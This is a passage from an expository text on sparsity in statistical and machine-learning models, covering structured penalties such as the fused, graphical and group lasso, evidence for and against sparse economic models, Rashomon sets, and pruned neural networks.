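where β₁₂ is the coefficient of the product. Dropping either of the pairs sets β₁₂ to zero, while the last term allows β₁₂ to be zero when β₁ and β₂ are not. With 50 variables, there are 1,225 possible two-way interactions. If four variables remain in the model, this rule leaves at most six interactions for a reader to examine.

The rule also removes one problem with centring. If an outcome equals x₁x₂ and x₁ is a temperature in Celsius, rewriting the formula in Fahrenheit adds a term in x₂ alone, because the two scales have different zero points. A model that follows the rule already contains that term, so changing the scale changes the coefficients but not the list of terms.

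### Neighbouring positions

Some variables have a natural order, such as positions along a chromosome or years of age. The fused lasso penalizes differences between neighbouring coefficients as well as the coefficients themselves:

average squared error + λ₁ × (sum of |βⱼ|) + λ₂ × (sum of |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁|)

The fused lasso suits data in which an effect stays the same over a stretch and then changes abruptly. In a tumour, for example, a stretch of chromosome may have extra copies, and a reader can see from the fitted model where that stretch begins and ends.

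The earlier age effect of 2 points for everyone aged 50 or over needed 30 coefficients with yearly indicators and one with thresholds. The fused lasso can handle this effect with yearly indicators, because their coefficients rise by 2 at age 50 and are otherwise constant. The differences between successive coefficients equal the threshold coefficients, so the λ₂ part of the penalty is a lasso on thresholds. Changing the penalty can therefore achieve the same thing as changing the basis. It also has the same weakness, because an effect that rises steadily by 0.1 a year has no flat stretches, and the fused lasso will tend to approximate it with a series of steps.

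### Networks of variables

The graphical lasso puts zeros in a description of how variables relate to one another, with no outcome to predict. It takes the table of sample covariances, S, and looks for an inverse covariance table, Θ, that maximises

log det Θ − trace(SΘ) − λ × (sum of |Θⱼₖ| over all pairs j ≠ k)

The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the data if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, and the last term pushes entries of Θ to zero. Under that distribution, a zero entry for two variables means they are conditionally independent, so once we know the values of all the other variables, neither provides any information about the other.

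For example, three genes might form a chain in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.25. The table of correlations has no zeros, but its inverse has a zero for the two ends, because their correlation is exactly what the middle gene would produce (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). A diagram drawn from the inverse would therefore have two links instead of three. If nobody had measured the middle gene, the same method would correctly link the two ends, so a link doesn't show that one gene acts on the other. The variables also need a common scale, since changing a variable's units changes how heavily the method penalizes its links.

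### Counting the possible patterns

Counting the possible patterns gives a rough measure of how much a structured penalty can help. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 variables from 1,000, so identifying one takes about 138 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. If a researcher knows that the variables form 100 groups of ten and that the 20 relevant ones fill two groups, only 4,950 patterns remain, and identifying one takes about 12 bits.

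Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, built a general theory on this kind of count. Their measure of a model's complexity is

complexity = (number of nonzero coefficients) + (bits needed to identify the pattern)

A researcher needs data for both parts, first to find the relevant variables and then to estimate their coefficients. In the example, using the groups reduces the complexity from 20 + 138 = 158 to 20 + 12 = 32. Huang and colleagues proved that, for random measurements without noise, a number of observations proportional to the complexity is enough to recover the coefficients exactly. With noise, their bound on the squared prediction error grows with the complexity divided by the number of observations.

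Knowing the groups would therefore cut the amount of data needed to about a fifth. This is a rough estimate, because the theory does not specify some constants and the result depends on the coding scheme. The simple codes in the paper take 219 and 15 bits instead of 138 and 12, which would cut the amount to about a seventh. Even a researcher who knew the exact pattern would need enough data to estimate 20 coefficients.

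A code can't be short for every pattern. For any valid code, the sum of 2^(−bits) over all patterns is at most 1, so 2^(−bits) can serve as the probability that the researcher assigns to a pattern before seeing the data. Giving some patterns shorter codes leaves less probability for the others. The strict group code assigns no probability to patterns that split a group.

Huang and colleagues also allow codes that mix groups with single variables. If half of the probability goes to each, the code for the two complete groups grows from 15 to 17 bits, and the code for 20 scattered variables grows from 219 to 239. Mixing lengthens the codes only slightly and protects against a wrong guess about the groups. Their algorithm builds a model by repeatedly adding the group or single variable that reduces the error most per unit of added complexity.

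The same approach works for connected regions of an image. In a picture with about a million pixels, naming 20 pixels separately takes 400 bits. If they form one connected region, 20 bits identify a starting pixel, and describing the region from there takes at most 5 bits per pixel. Four of these show which of the pixel's four neighbours to add, and the fifth allows for jumps to a separate region.

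### When the groups are wrong

Suppose the researcher uses the same 100 groups of ten, but the 20 relevant variables are in 20 different groups. The group lasso must then keep all 20 groups, or 200 variables, to include the relevant ones. Choosing 20 groups out of 100 takes 69 bits, compared with 138 for choosing the variables one by one. But the model has 200 coefficients to estimate, so its complexity is 269 instead of 158. A biologist who wanted a short list for the next experiment would get 200 genes, 180 of them irrelevant.

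Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, derived upper bounds on the squared error in the coefficients. Apart from constants and a term for the level of confidence, the bounds are

group lasso: (k + g ln m) / n

lasso: (s ln p) / n

Here s of the p variables are relevant, g of the m groups contain them, those g groups contain k variables in total, and n is the number of observations. In the 1,000-variable example, the group lasso's bound is about a fifth of the lasso's if the groups are right, and about twice the lasso's if each relevant variable is in a different group.

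They tested this on simulated data with 512 variables, 64 of them relevant, and 192 observations. The table shows the error in the estimated coefficients relative to the size of the true ones, for one data set of each kind. Averages over 100 data sets showed the same trend.

| Groups | Variables in the groups that matter | Lasso error | Group lasso error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, all relevant or all irrelevant | 64 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
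| Groups of 16, only partly relevant | 256 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The group lasso recovered the coefficients almost perfectly from data on which the lasso did badly when it was given the right groups, but its error was nearly twice the lasso's when the groups were wrong. Huang and Zhang varied the group size and found that the group lasso's results began to get worse once the groups mixed relevant and irrelevant variables.

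The group lasso also favours large groups, which is a problem when groups differ in size. In another simulation, half of the groups had a single variable and the others were large. The group lasso did worse than the lasso when all the relevant groups were single variables. Huang and Zhang argue that adjusting the penalty for each group separately wouldn't fix this in theory and would be impractical because there would be too many settings to tune.

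A researcher who is unsure about the groups can compare the two methods' predictions on held-out data. This comparison would probably reveal an error as large as the one in the table. But as with the choice of basis, it can't help the researcher choose between two groupings that predict equally well.

### Why selecting pixels explains little

Groups and neighbours are useful only if each variable means the same thing throughout the data. Cancer volume has the same meaning for every patient, but the pixel in row 10, column 12 of a photograph may show a dog's ear in one picture and the sky in the next. A reader would learn very little from a lasso that selected this pixel, even if the selection were stable and improved the predictions. In aligned images, such as brain scans that all have the same region in the same place, each position does have a fixed meaning, so a connected patch of nonzero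 coefficients can be informative.

In ordinary photographs, the relationships between nearby pixels have a more consistent meaning. An edge is a sharp change in brightness between neighbours, and it is an edge wherever it appears. A suitable sparsity pattern therefore keeps all the pixels but connects each unit of a neural network to only a small patch of them. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) writes the rule for inputs arranged in a line: the weight between input j and unit i can be nonzero only if

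|i − j| ≤ k/2

where k is the width of the patch. A network with this pattern is locally connected. A convolutional network goes further by using the same weights in every patch, so that a unit that detects an edge in one corner has counterparts across the picture.

Restricting each unit to a small patch of the picture sets most of its weights to zero. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and a unit connected to a patch of 9 by 9 pixels uses 243 of them, so about 92% of its weights are zero. The model still uses every pixel because other units cover the rest of the picture.

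In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) measured how much local connections contribute to accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers classified 87.1% of the test pictures correctly. Giving each patch its own weights reduced this only to 85.9%, but connecting every unit in the first layer to every pixel reduced it to 78.6%. Most of the advantage of convolution in this network therefore came from the placement of the zeros.

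### Learning the groups

People designed the local pattern because they already knew how pictures work. For many other kinds of data, nobody knows the right pattern, so researchers have tried to learn it.

Learning groups from a single regression is difficult. If genes 1 to 5 all have nonzero coefficients, they could be one group of five or two groups that both happen to matter. Results for a second outcome might settle the question, for example if only genes 1 and 2 matter there. Frecon and co-authors proposed a method in 2018 that uses many outcomes in this way. *Relax and penalize* (2023) describes the general set-up, which has two levels:

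1. For a proposed set of groups, fit a group lasso to each of several regression problems.
2. Measure the errors of the fitted models on validation data, change the groups to reduce these errors, and return to step 1.

Researchers call this bilevel learning because one optimisation is inside another. The search is easier if a gene can at first belong partly to several groups, and a final rounding step assigns it to one. The method needs several related problems that share the same groups, and validation data for each, so it doesn't suit a hospital with only one outcome and 60 patients.

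Another option is to cluster similar predictors and then run a group lasso on the clusters. *Learning under Latent Group Sparsity via Diffusion on Networks* (2025) warns that the clusters may be unreliable when nobody knows how many groups there are. Its method uses a penalty based on diffusion for a time t through a network of variables, so it doesn't have to estimate the groups. At t = 0 this is the ordinary lasso penalty, and at a suitable larger t it behaves like the group lasso penalty. The researcher tunes t to get the best predictions, so the method can fall back on the lasso if the group structure is weak.

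This method protects against the worst effects of wrong groups, but it assumes that variables related in the network also tend to matter together. Two genes could have similar activity in every sample even though only one affects the disease. The method also gives a reader less information than a list of named pathways, because its output doesn't identify the groups.

### Local connections that emerged from training

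Neyshabur also tried to obtain local connections without building them in. He trained the network whose first layer was fully connected, with 256 million weights in total, using a method called β-lasso. This method added a lasso penalty and, after each step, set every weight with an absolute value below a threshold to zero. With the threshold at 50 times the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of the network with designed local connections. The lasso penalty without the threshold reached 82.5%.

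The surviving weights in the first layer were mostly local and fewer than in the designed network. Many units used only some scattered pixels within a neighbourhood, presumably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. The program had no information about which pixels were neighbours, so rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same way would not have changed its accuracy. A convolutional network, by contrast, depends on the original layout.

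Neyshabur reasons much as Huang and colleagues do, using the number of bits needed to describe the network to bound the gap between training and test error. The bits needed to locate each nonzero weight grow only with the logarithm of the number of weights available, so starting with far too many connections need not make the gap large if training removes most of them. The bound requires choosing a coding scheme before seeing the training data, and Giannone and colleagues place a similar requirement on the choice of basis.

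The accuracies matched those of convolutional networks from about 2013, so they were already modest in 2020. Training took 4,000 passes through the data, and the program didn't use the zeros to save memory or computation. Training also used altered copies of the pictures, which requires someone to know which alterations leave a picture's class unchanged.

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, found local connections without a sparsity penalty or altered copies. They used nearly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They pruned it by repeating three steps:

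1. Train the network.
2. In each hidden layer, remove the 30% of the remaining weights that are smallest in absolute value.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had early in the first training run.

After 13 rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, and accuracy on new pictures had risen from under 9% to over 12%. This is very low for a network that classifies photographs, though well above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

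Some units in the first layer kept many more inputs than the 31 or so that random pruning to 1% would have left each unit, and removing these units reduced accuracy the most. Their inputs usually formed small patches or short lines, often horizontal or vertical. Some had positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other, so they responded to edges, as units in convolutional networks do. A reader can see what such a unit detects, which would be much harder with 3,072 nonzero weights. But seeing what single units detect doesn't explain how the network combines edges to recognise a dog.

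### What the data must contain

Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the experiment with fewer pictures. The benefit of pruning shrank as they removed data, and it disappeared at 2% of the original set, or about 26,000 pictures. The surviving connections then looked like the result of random pruning. The researchers think that with too little data, the random variation in the weights is as large as the differences that reflect the pictures, so the size of a weight no longer indicates its importance. The 26,000 figure isn't a general minimum. Neyshabur obtained local connections from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, using a different method and adding altered copies of the pictures.

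The right sparsity pattern depends on what the model has to predict as well as on the inputs. The researchers merged the 1,000 classes into ten in two ways: by meaning, with classes such as "dog" and "device", and arbitrarily, by class number. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful classes but at most 13% on the arbitrary ones. Local connections appeared only with the meaningful classes, even though the pictures were the same.

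Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, looked for the property of pictures that makes the local pattern appear. They generated artificial pictures from a normal distribution with the same average and pairwise pixel correlations as the real ones. These pictures had no sharp edges, because an edge involves relationships among three or more pixels that pairwise correlations can't capture. Pruning a network trained on them produced no local pattern.

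The researchers used only pairwise correlations to find the combinations of pixels that account for most of the variation in real pictures. These combinations were waves that spread across the whole picture, even though pairwise correlations do show which pixels are close together. Combinations chosen to be as far as possible from a normal distribution were mostly local. Repeated pruning also favours such combinations. In each round, it tended to remove the weights whose removal moved a unit's total input further from a normal distribution. Removing the same share of weights all at once gave a less local result.

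Training can produce local connections even without pruning. Ingrosso and Goldt showed this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) by training a fully connected network on artificial data with local, non-normal structure. Researchers still disagree about what kind of non-normal data is needed. According to Redman and colleagues, the mathematical analysis in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) requires inputs with a flatter distribution than the normal one. In their own experiments, local connections appeared even though the units' total inputs had a more sharply peaked distribution.

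Learning the pattern may also produce worse results than building it in. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) tested networks on recordings of spoken digits, split into 700 frequency channels. Each unit received 74 neighbouring channels in one set of networks, and about the same number of randomly chosen channels in another. The networks with neighbouring channels were more accurate at every size tested, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the frequencies before assigning the channels. The number of zeros was about the same throughout, so the benefit came from their arrangement.

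The best arrangement depended on the task. For videos of hand and arm gestures, connecting each unit to a single direction of motion helped, but connecting it to a single patch of the picture did not. For videos of photographs moving on a screen, the opposite was true. Every photograph moved in the same way, so the motion didn't help identify what it showed.

Adorante and colleagues then gave every unit all 700 frequency channels and added a lasso penalty to the input weights. Most of these weights fell to zero and accuracy improved, but the networks with neighbouring channels were still more accurate. The surviving inputs formed broad, overlapping bands, and 26 of the 110 units in one network had no sound input at all. Three other penalty strengths, each tried once, didn't recover the designed pattern either. The networks were trained on only about 6,500 recordings, so a lack of data could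 partly explain the shortfall, as in Pellegrini and Biroli's smaller experiments.

The advantage of neighbouring channels also shrank when the researchers gave each unit more internal memory. With the largest memories, random channels worked about as well as neighbouring ones for the spoken digits, and the gap for gestures was much smaller. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have little reason to prefer the arrangement that follows the frequency scale, even though it is easier for a person to read.

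## When no small set of variables carries the signal

All the methods described so far work best when most parameters hardly matter. If hundreds of variables each have a small effect, no sparsity pattern is right, but the lasso will still select only a few of them.

### The bet on sparsity

The best-known reason for assuming sparsity anyway comes from a 2001 textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. They advised statisticians to "bet on sparsity" by using a method that does well on sparse problems, because no method does well on dense ones.

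Suppose a researcher has 1,000 uncorrelated predictors and 100 noiseless observations. If only five coefficients are nonzero, the lasso can usually find them. If all 1,000 are nonzero and similar in size, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, because there are 100 equations for 1,000 unknowns. Ridge regression will then explain only about 10% of the variation in new cases, and no other method can be expected to do much better without further information. Assuming sparsity therefore helps a lot if the truth is sparse and does little harm otherwise.

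*Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) notes that it is often enough for most variables to have very little explanatory power, rather than exactly none, but still calls this a very strong assumption.

Betting on sparsity is less attractive when a dense method can do well, which can happen when there are more observations than variables or when the variables are highly correlated. For example, a hundred economic indicators may mostly rise and fall with the business cycle, and ridge regression then needs to estimate only a few combinations of them accurately.

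Betting on sparsity also involves estimation error, and the risk is greater for someone who interprets the model. A dense model that predicts badly is at least recognizable as a failure, but a list of ten variables can be mistaken for a discovery even if the other 990 matter just as much.

### Six economic data sets

Giannone and colleagues tried to find out how often economists would win this bet. They couldn't use a method that assumes sparsity or one that rules it out, so they used a model that allows for both. Each coefficient is either

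- zero, with probability 1 − q, or
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ², with probability q.

Here σ² is the noise variance. The inclusion probability q controls how many variables are in the model, and γ controls how large their coefficients tend to be. For example, 130 uncorrelated predictors could explain half of the variation in an outcome through 13 coefficients of about 0.28σ or through 130 coefficients of about 0.09σ.

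Separating q from γ matters because a method can prevent overfitting by dropping variables or by shrinking their coefficients. If it can't shrink coefficients, it has to drop variables, so it almost automatically produces sparse models. Giannone and colleagues treated all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance, then calculated which values were most probable given the data.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Result |
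|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23% included |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | Dense |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | Slightly favours dense, but very uncertain |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Between sparse and dense |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
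| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Murder rates were the only clearly sparse case. The square of income per person was in the model 65% of the time, one other variable about 10% of the time, and the rest much less often. (The abortion rate, whose effect the original study wanted to estimate, was always in the model.)

The industrial production data showed fairly clearly how many predictors to include, but not which ones. The best models used about 30 of the 130 predictors. If these had always been the same 30, the other 100 would have had inclusion probabilities near zero, but no predictor was consistently left out. Many of the indicators probably carry similar information, so different sets of 30 can fit about equally well. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at small models (those with a low q), some variables stood out more. A researcher who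 was sure in advance that the model was small would therefore see a clearer pattern than the data support.

They also checked their method on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. When the predictors explained only 5% of the variation, the method tended to overestimate sparsity. When they explained 25% or 50%, its estimates were close to the truth. The lasso was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained a lot of the variation. When all 100 mattered, it greatly overestimated sparsity.

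A rough calculation shows why. With uncorrelated predictors and the penalty Giannone and colleagues used, the lasso sets a coefficient to zero if its least-squares value is below about 0.27σ. If five equal coefficients explain half of the variation, each is about 0.45σ, and the lasso will usually keep them. If 100 equal coefficients explain that half, each is 0.1σ, and the lasso will drop nearly all of them.

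Giannone and colleagues then compared predictions on data they had not used for fitting. For industrial production, they fitted the models to the 1960s, predicted 1970, then added a year of data and repeated the process, 45 times in all. Except for murder rates, models limited to a handful of predictors generally did worse than an average over models of all sizes. Picking a single small model was typically worse still. The lasso and other selection methods beat the average over models in only a few cases, and by small margins.

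### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, repeated the analysis on five of the six data sets and questioned what the inclusion probabilities mean. In the data on overall US stock returns, two predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, but when they were in the model, their coefficients were close to zero and about as likely to be negative as positive. A variable with a tiny coefficient barely changes the fit, so the data provide little evidence for or against including it. Counting included variables can therefore make a model look denser than it is in practice.

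They also added two columns of random numbers to each data set. A good method should exclude them.

| Outcome | Inclusion probabilities of the two random variables |
|---|---|
| Murder rates | 1.6% and 3.9% |
| Industrial production | 12.2% and 21.1% |
| Court rulings | 20.0% and 18.7% |
| Economic growth across countries | 56.1% and 55.2% |
| Return on US shares above Treasury bills | 71.0% and 48.4% |

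Every variable has a 50% prior chance of inclusion in the model. The figures in the last two rows are mostly close to that, which suggests that these data sets contain too little information to exclude a useless variable. Their apparent density is therefore weak evidence that the true model is dense. The test is rough, since Fava and Lopes used only one pair of random variables for each data set.

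They also replaced the normal distribution for the nonzero coefficients with one that makes very large values more likely. The number of variables with an inclusion probability above 50% fell from 106 to 30 for the court rulings, and only seven of 130 were left for industrial production. Seven variables may still not be enough, because near-duplicates can split the inclusions between them and all fall below 50%. Giannone and colleagues had also tried a more flexible distribution, a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal, and their results hardly changed.

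Fava and Lopes agree that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence, but they think this method is too sensitive to its prior to provide that evidence. They don't claim that economic data are generally sparse. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) supports their point about priors. It compares several priors for models that predict a set of economic series from their past values. Ranked from sparse to dense, the fitted models were in a similar order to their priors.

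Two papers from 2026 on asset prices reach different conclusions about sparsity. Both choose among many candidate factors, which are sources of risk that might explain why some assets earn more than others. Researchers have usually chosen about five. In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026), a prior that favoured models this small gave worse results than a neutral one, although the model it produced still did better than earlier ones.

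In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), whether the sparse or the dense model did better depended on the number of candidate factors. The dense model did better with a shorter list, but as the list grew, it largely stopped improving while the sparse model kept getting better. With the longest list, the sparse model's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.59, against 3.53 for the dense model. This lead is very small, and the sparse model is sparse only by comparison with very large models. A longer list may help because it is more likely to contain a few factors that can stand in for many others, much as a list of both samples and waves made a short description of the tone and the click possible.

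### Two tests of sparsity

Kolesár and colleagues developed tests that don't require a prior for the coefficients. The tests compare sparse methods with ordinary least squares, which doesn't assume sparsity.

The first test compares two estimates of a treatment's effect. If a few controls really do account for nearly all the confounding, both methods estimate the same effect, and the sparse method does so more precisely. The difference between the two estimates should then have a standard error of about

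√(least-squares standard error² − sparse standard error²)

Economists often report a sparse estimate beside a least-squares one to check that the least-squares result is robust. Kolesár and colleagues argue that this gets the logic backwards, because a large gap between the two is a sign that the sparsity assumption has failed. With a fifth as many controls as observations and fairly uniform errors, the standard error of the gap under sparsity is half that of the sparse estimate, so a gap of more than about one sparse standard error is evidence against sparsity.

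The second test compares how well the two methods fit the data. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 200 controls, and the noise has a variance of 1. If the lasso has kept everything that matters, its squared errors should add up to about 1,000. Least squares also fits some of the noise with its 200 coefficients, which reduces the total to about 800. So the gap should be about 200 even if every control the lasso dropped is useless. If all observations have equal influence on the fit, the gap has a standard deviation of about 18, and the test rejects sparsity at the 5% level when the gap is larger than 229.

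Kolesár and colleagues ran the second test once for the outcome and once for the treatment, because post-double-selection relies on sparsity in both. The table shows p-values for the three studies whose controls they had recoded, which cover crime, Black workers' jobs and voting. Values below 5% count as rejections.

| Outcome | Gap between the estimates | Fit for the outcome | Fit for the treatment |
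|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Property crime | 82.6% | 12.0% | 28.8% |
| Murder | 21.0% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Trump vote compared with earlier Republicans | 6.1% | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Trump vote, 2016 election | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Trump vote, primaries | 15.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

At least one of the three tests rejected sparsity for each outcome except property crime. Running three tests increases the chance of a false alarm, but the smallest p-value for each of the other six outcomes is 0.4% or less. In simulations based on the same studies, the tests didn't reject true sparsity noticeably more often than they should. For five of the seven outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every coding the researchers tried.

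The murder results are consistent with those of Giannone and colleagues, who used data from the same study. Neither analysis gives a reason to doubt that a few variables are enough to predict murder rates. But predicting abortion rates apparently takes many controls, and a researcher estimating the effect of abortion on murder has to account for those too.

A rejection means that too many controls matter for the sparse methods to be reliable, not that every control matters. Passing the tests doesn't prove sparsity, because nobody has worked out how often they miss a dense model.

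### Why a small model may still predict well

Even if many variables carry signal, a small model may predict almost as well as a large one. In Giannone and colleagues' data on individual shares, the best-supported models had more than a handful of predictors, yet all the methods they compared had practically the same prediction error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for most problems involving tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as medical or criminal records, very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones. She is responding to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Breiman had also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts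 of the same crimes. Rudin thinks this effect undermines his claim about complexity, because if there are a great many good models, some of them are probably simple.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) made this argument precise. It defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that kind in the set. Suppose the ratio is 1% for a large class of complex models, and the simple models are like a random sample from that class. Then 460 simple models have a 99% chance of including at least one from the set. If the ratio were one in a million, it would take about 4.6 million simple models for the same chance.

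The researchers acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones. Their more realistic version assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of some complex model, it must then also contain a simple model.

Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one classifier is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%. If we flip 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes at random, their error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. The measured error rates also vary more from sample to sample. With 200 test cases, the standard error of the first classifier's error rate rises from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

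Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads analysts to simpler models:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error more variable.
2. Complex models then do noticeably worse on new data than on the data used to fit them.
3. An analyst who checks for this with held-out data switches to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are close to the best one in that class, so an even simpler model may do about as well.

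They tested several of these steps. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees. Across 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables. They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and listed every good tree of a limited depth. On average, the number of good trees increased with the noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that with noisy data, models of very different complexity can all belong to the same Rashomon set.

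Rudin gives the example of her team's project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods the team tried did better than logistic regression, a simple linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. The engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

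She also has a broader idea of simplicity than Breiman did. It includes small decision trees and models that add up one curve per variable, so that risk can, for example, fall with age and then level off. The trees Breiman knew were built one split at a time, whereas exact searches can now find the best small tree, often within minutes. This may explain part of the disagreement with Giannone and colleagues, whose small models were linear and sometimes fitted to fewer than 100 observations.

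Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments, and much of their analysis covers only yes-or-no predictions scored as right or wrong. The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best of their own kind, so many two-level trees could be nearly as good as the best two-level tree and still be much worse than a neural network. An analyst has to check for this on held-out data. The 2019 paper suggests trying several standard methods first, and looking for a small model if they all perform about equally well.

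Rudin excludes image recognition and language, where the right answer is usually certain given the input and large neural networks clearly do better. A small model that predicts well may be one of thousands. Breiman worried that two statisticians could fit the same data equally well and reach different conclusions about how nature works. Rudin accepts this, and recommends studying causes and the importance of variables with methods that don't depend on a single model.

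### Twelve thousand variants for height

Human height shows that noise alone doesn't guarantee a small accurate model. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 genetic variants to height. Together these explain around 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry, so there is plenty of noise in the sense used here. But if the variants contributed equally, each would explain only about 0.003%. Even if the 20 strongest each explained ten times that much, together they would explain less than 1%. The signal is spread across too many variants for a model that uses only a few of them to come close to the full model.

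A short list would also mislead readers into thinking that a few genes control height. A small study would produce such a list because of its sample size, since a variant of average strength needs a sample of about 900,000 people to have an even chance of passing geneticists' usual test. In Giannone and colleagues' simulations, the lasso also produced models that were too sparse.

The full model is sparse by proportion, since well over 99% of the millions of common variants have no known link to height. But nobody can read 12,000 coefficients, so the number of nonzero parameters matters to a reader, not the percentage of zeros.

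A simple model that uses only the average height of a person's parents predicts adult height roughly as well as the 12,000 variants do. That may be all a doctor needs to check whether a child is growing normally, but a biologist can't use it to learn which genes affect growth.

### Fitting a dense model and publishing a sparse summary

Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, distinguish two reasons for selecting variables. A scientist running a controlled experiment may want to know which effects are exactly zero, and needs a model that allows for exact zeros. But many analysts only want a short description of the main relationships. As a compromise, these analysts can fit whatever model the data support, dense or not, and select variables afterwards.

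In this procedure, the analyst first fits a model that shrinks weak coefficients without having to remove them. Then, for each possible number of variables, the analyst looks for the equation of that size that best reproduces the full model's *predictions*. This gives a series of increasingly long equations, and the analyst can report how much accuracy each one loses.

Suppose a dense model has ten uncorrelated predictors of equal variance. Three have coefficients of 3, 2 and 1, and the other seven each have a coefficient of 0.5. The variance of the model's predictions is proportional to 9 + 4 + 1 + 7 × 0.25 = 15.75, and the first three variables account for 14 of this, or 89%. If the full model explains 50% of the variation in the outcome, the three-variable summary explains about 44%. An analyst could publish the short equation with both percentages, and many readers would consider the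 loss acceptable. If the model instead had 100 equal coefficients, a five-variable summary would keep only 5% of the variance of the model's predictions, and readers could see from the published figure that they shouldn't rely on the summary.

A zero in such a summary means that leaving out the variable reduces accuracy only slightly, not that the variable has no effect. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, this loss measures the summary's descriptive accuracy. A lasso equation published by itself doesn't provide that measure because there is no fuller model to compare it with.

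Selecting variables by their inclusion probabilities is a common alternative. With uncorrelated predictors, keeping every variable with a probability above 50% gives the best predictions of any single model. Hahn and Carvalho point out that real predictors are almost never uncorrelated, and that rules like this are applied to each variable separately, so they can drop both of two near-identical thermometers. A summary fitted to the full model's predictions would normally keep one of them, though which one may be arbitrary. The reported loss would be close to zero either way, so it doesn't show whether the other thermometer would have done just as well.

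## Language models trained with most of their weights at zero

Pruning removes weights from the network itself, whereas a sparse summary leaves the dense model unchanged. Engineers usually prune to save memory and computation. But a network that stays accurate after losing most of its weights seems to contain a much simpler network, and researchers hoped that pruning would reveal it.

### Pruning a finished network

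Frankle and Bau (*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, 2019) tested this idea on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They used pictures in which people had labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes, and looked for units that responded to one of these concepts. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap between the area where it was most active and the area showing the concept was more than 5% of the two areas combined, which is a lenient standard. They then removed 20% of the remaining weights at a time and retrained the network after each round.

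Pruning hardly changed the number of interpretable units until about 17% of the weights were left, and accuracy began to fall at around the same point. Pellegrini and Biroli's units did become easier to read after pruning, but their network was fully connected at first, so pruning could reveal local connections, whereas ResNet-50's connections are already local by design.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) examined whole decisions instead of single units, using a picture classifier with the same basic design as most language models. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang searched for a circuit that decides whether a picture shows that class. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions while every other part stayed fixed at its average value, a method called mean ablation.

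A typical circuit in the dense model contained about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 parts, or 15.0%. After Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model, the circuits were slightly larger, at 15.6% to 15.9% of the parts. They contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

The circuits contained the weights each class depended on. When Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the pruned weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

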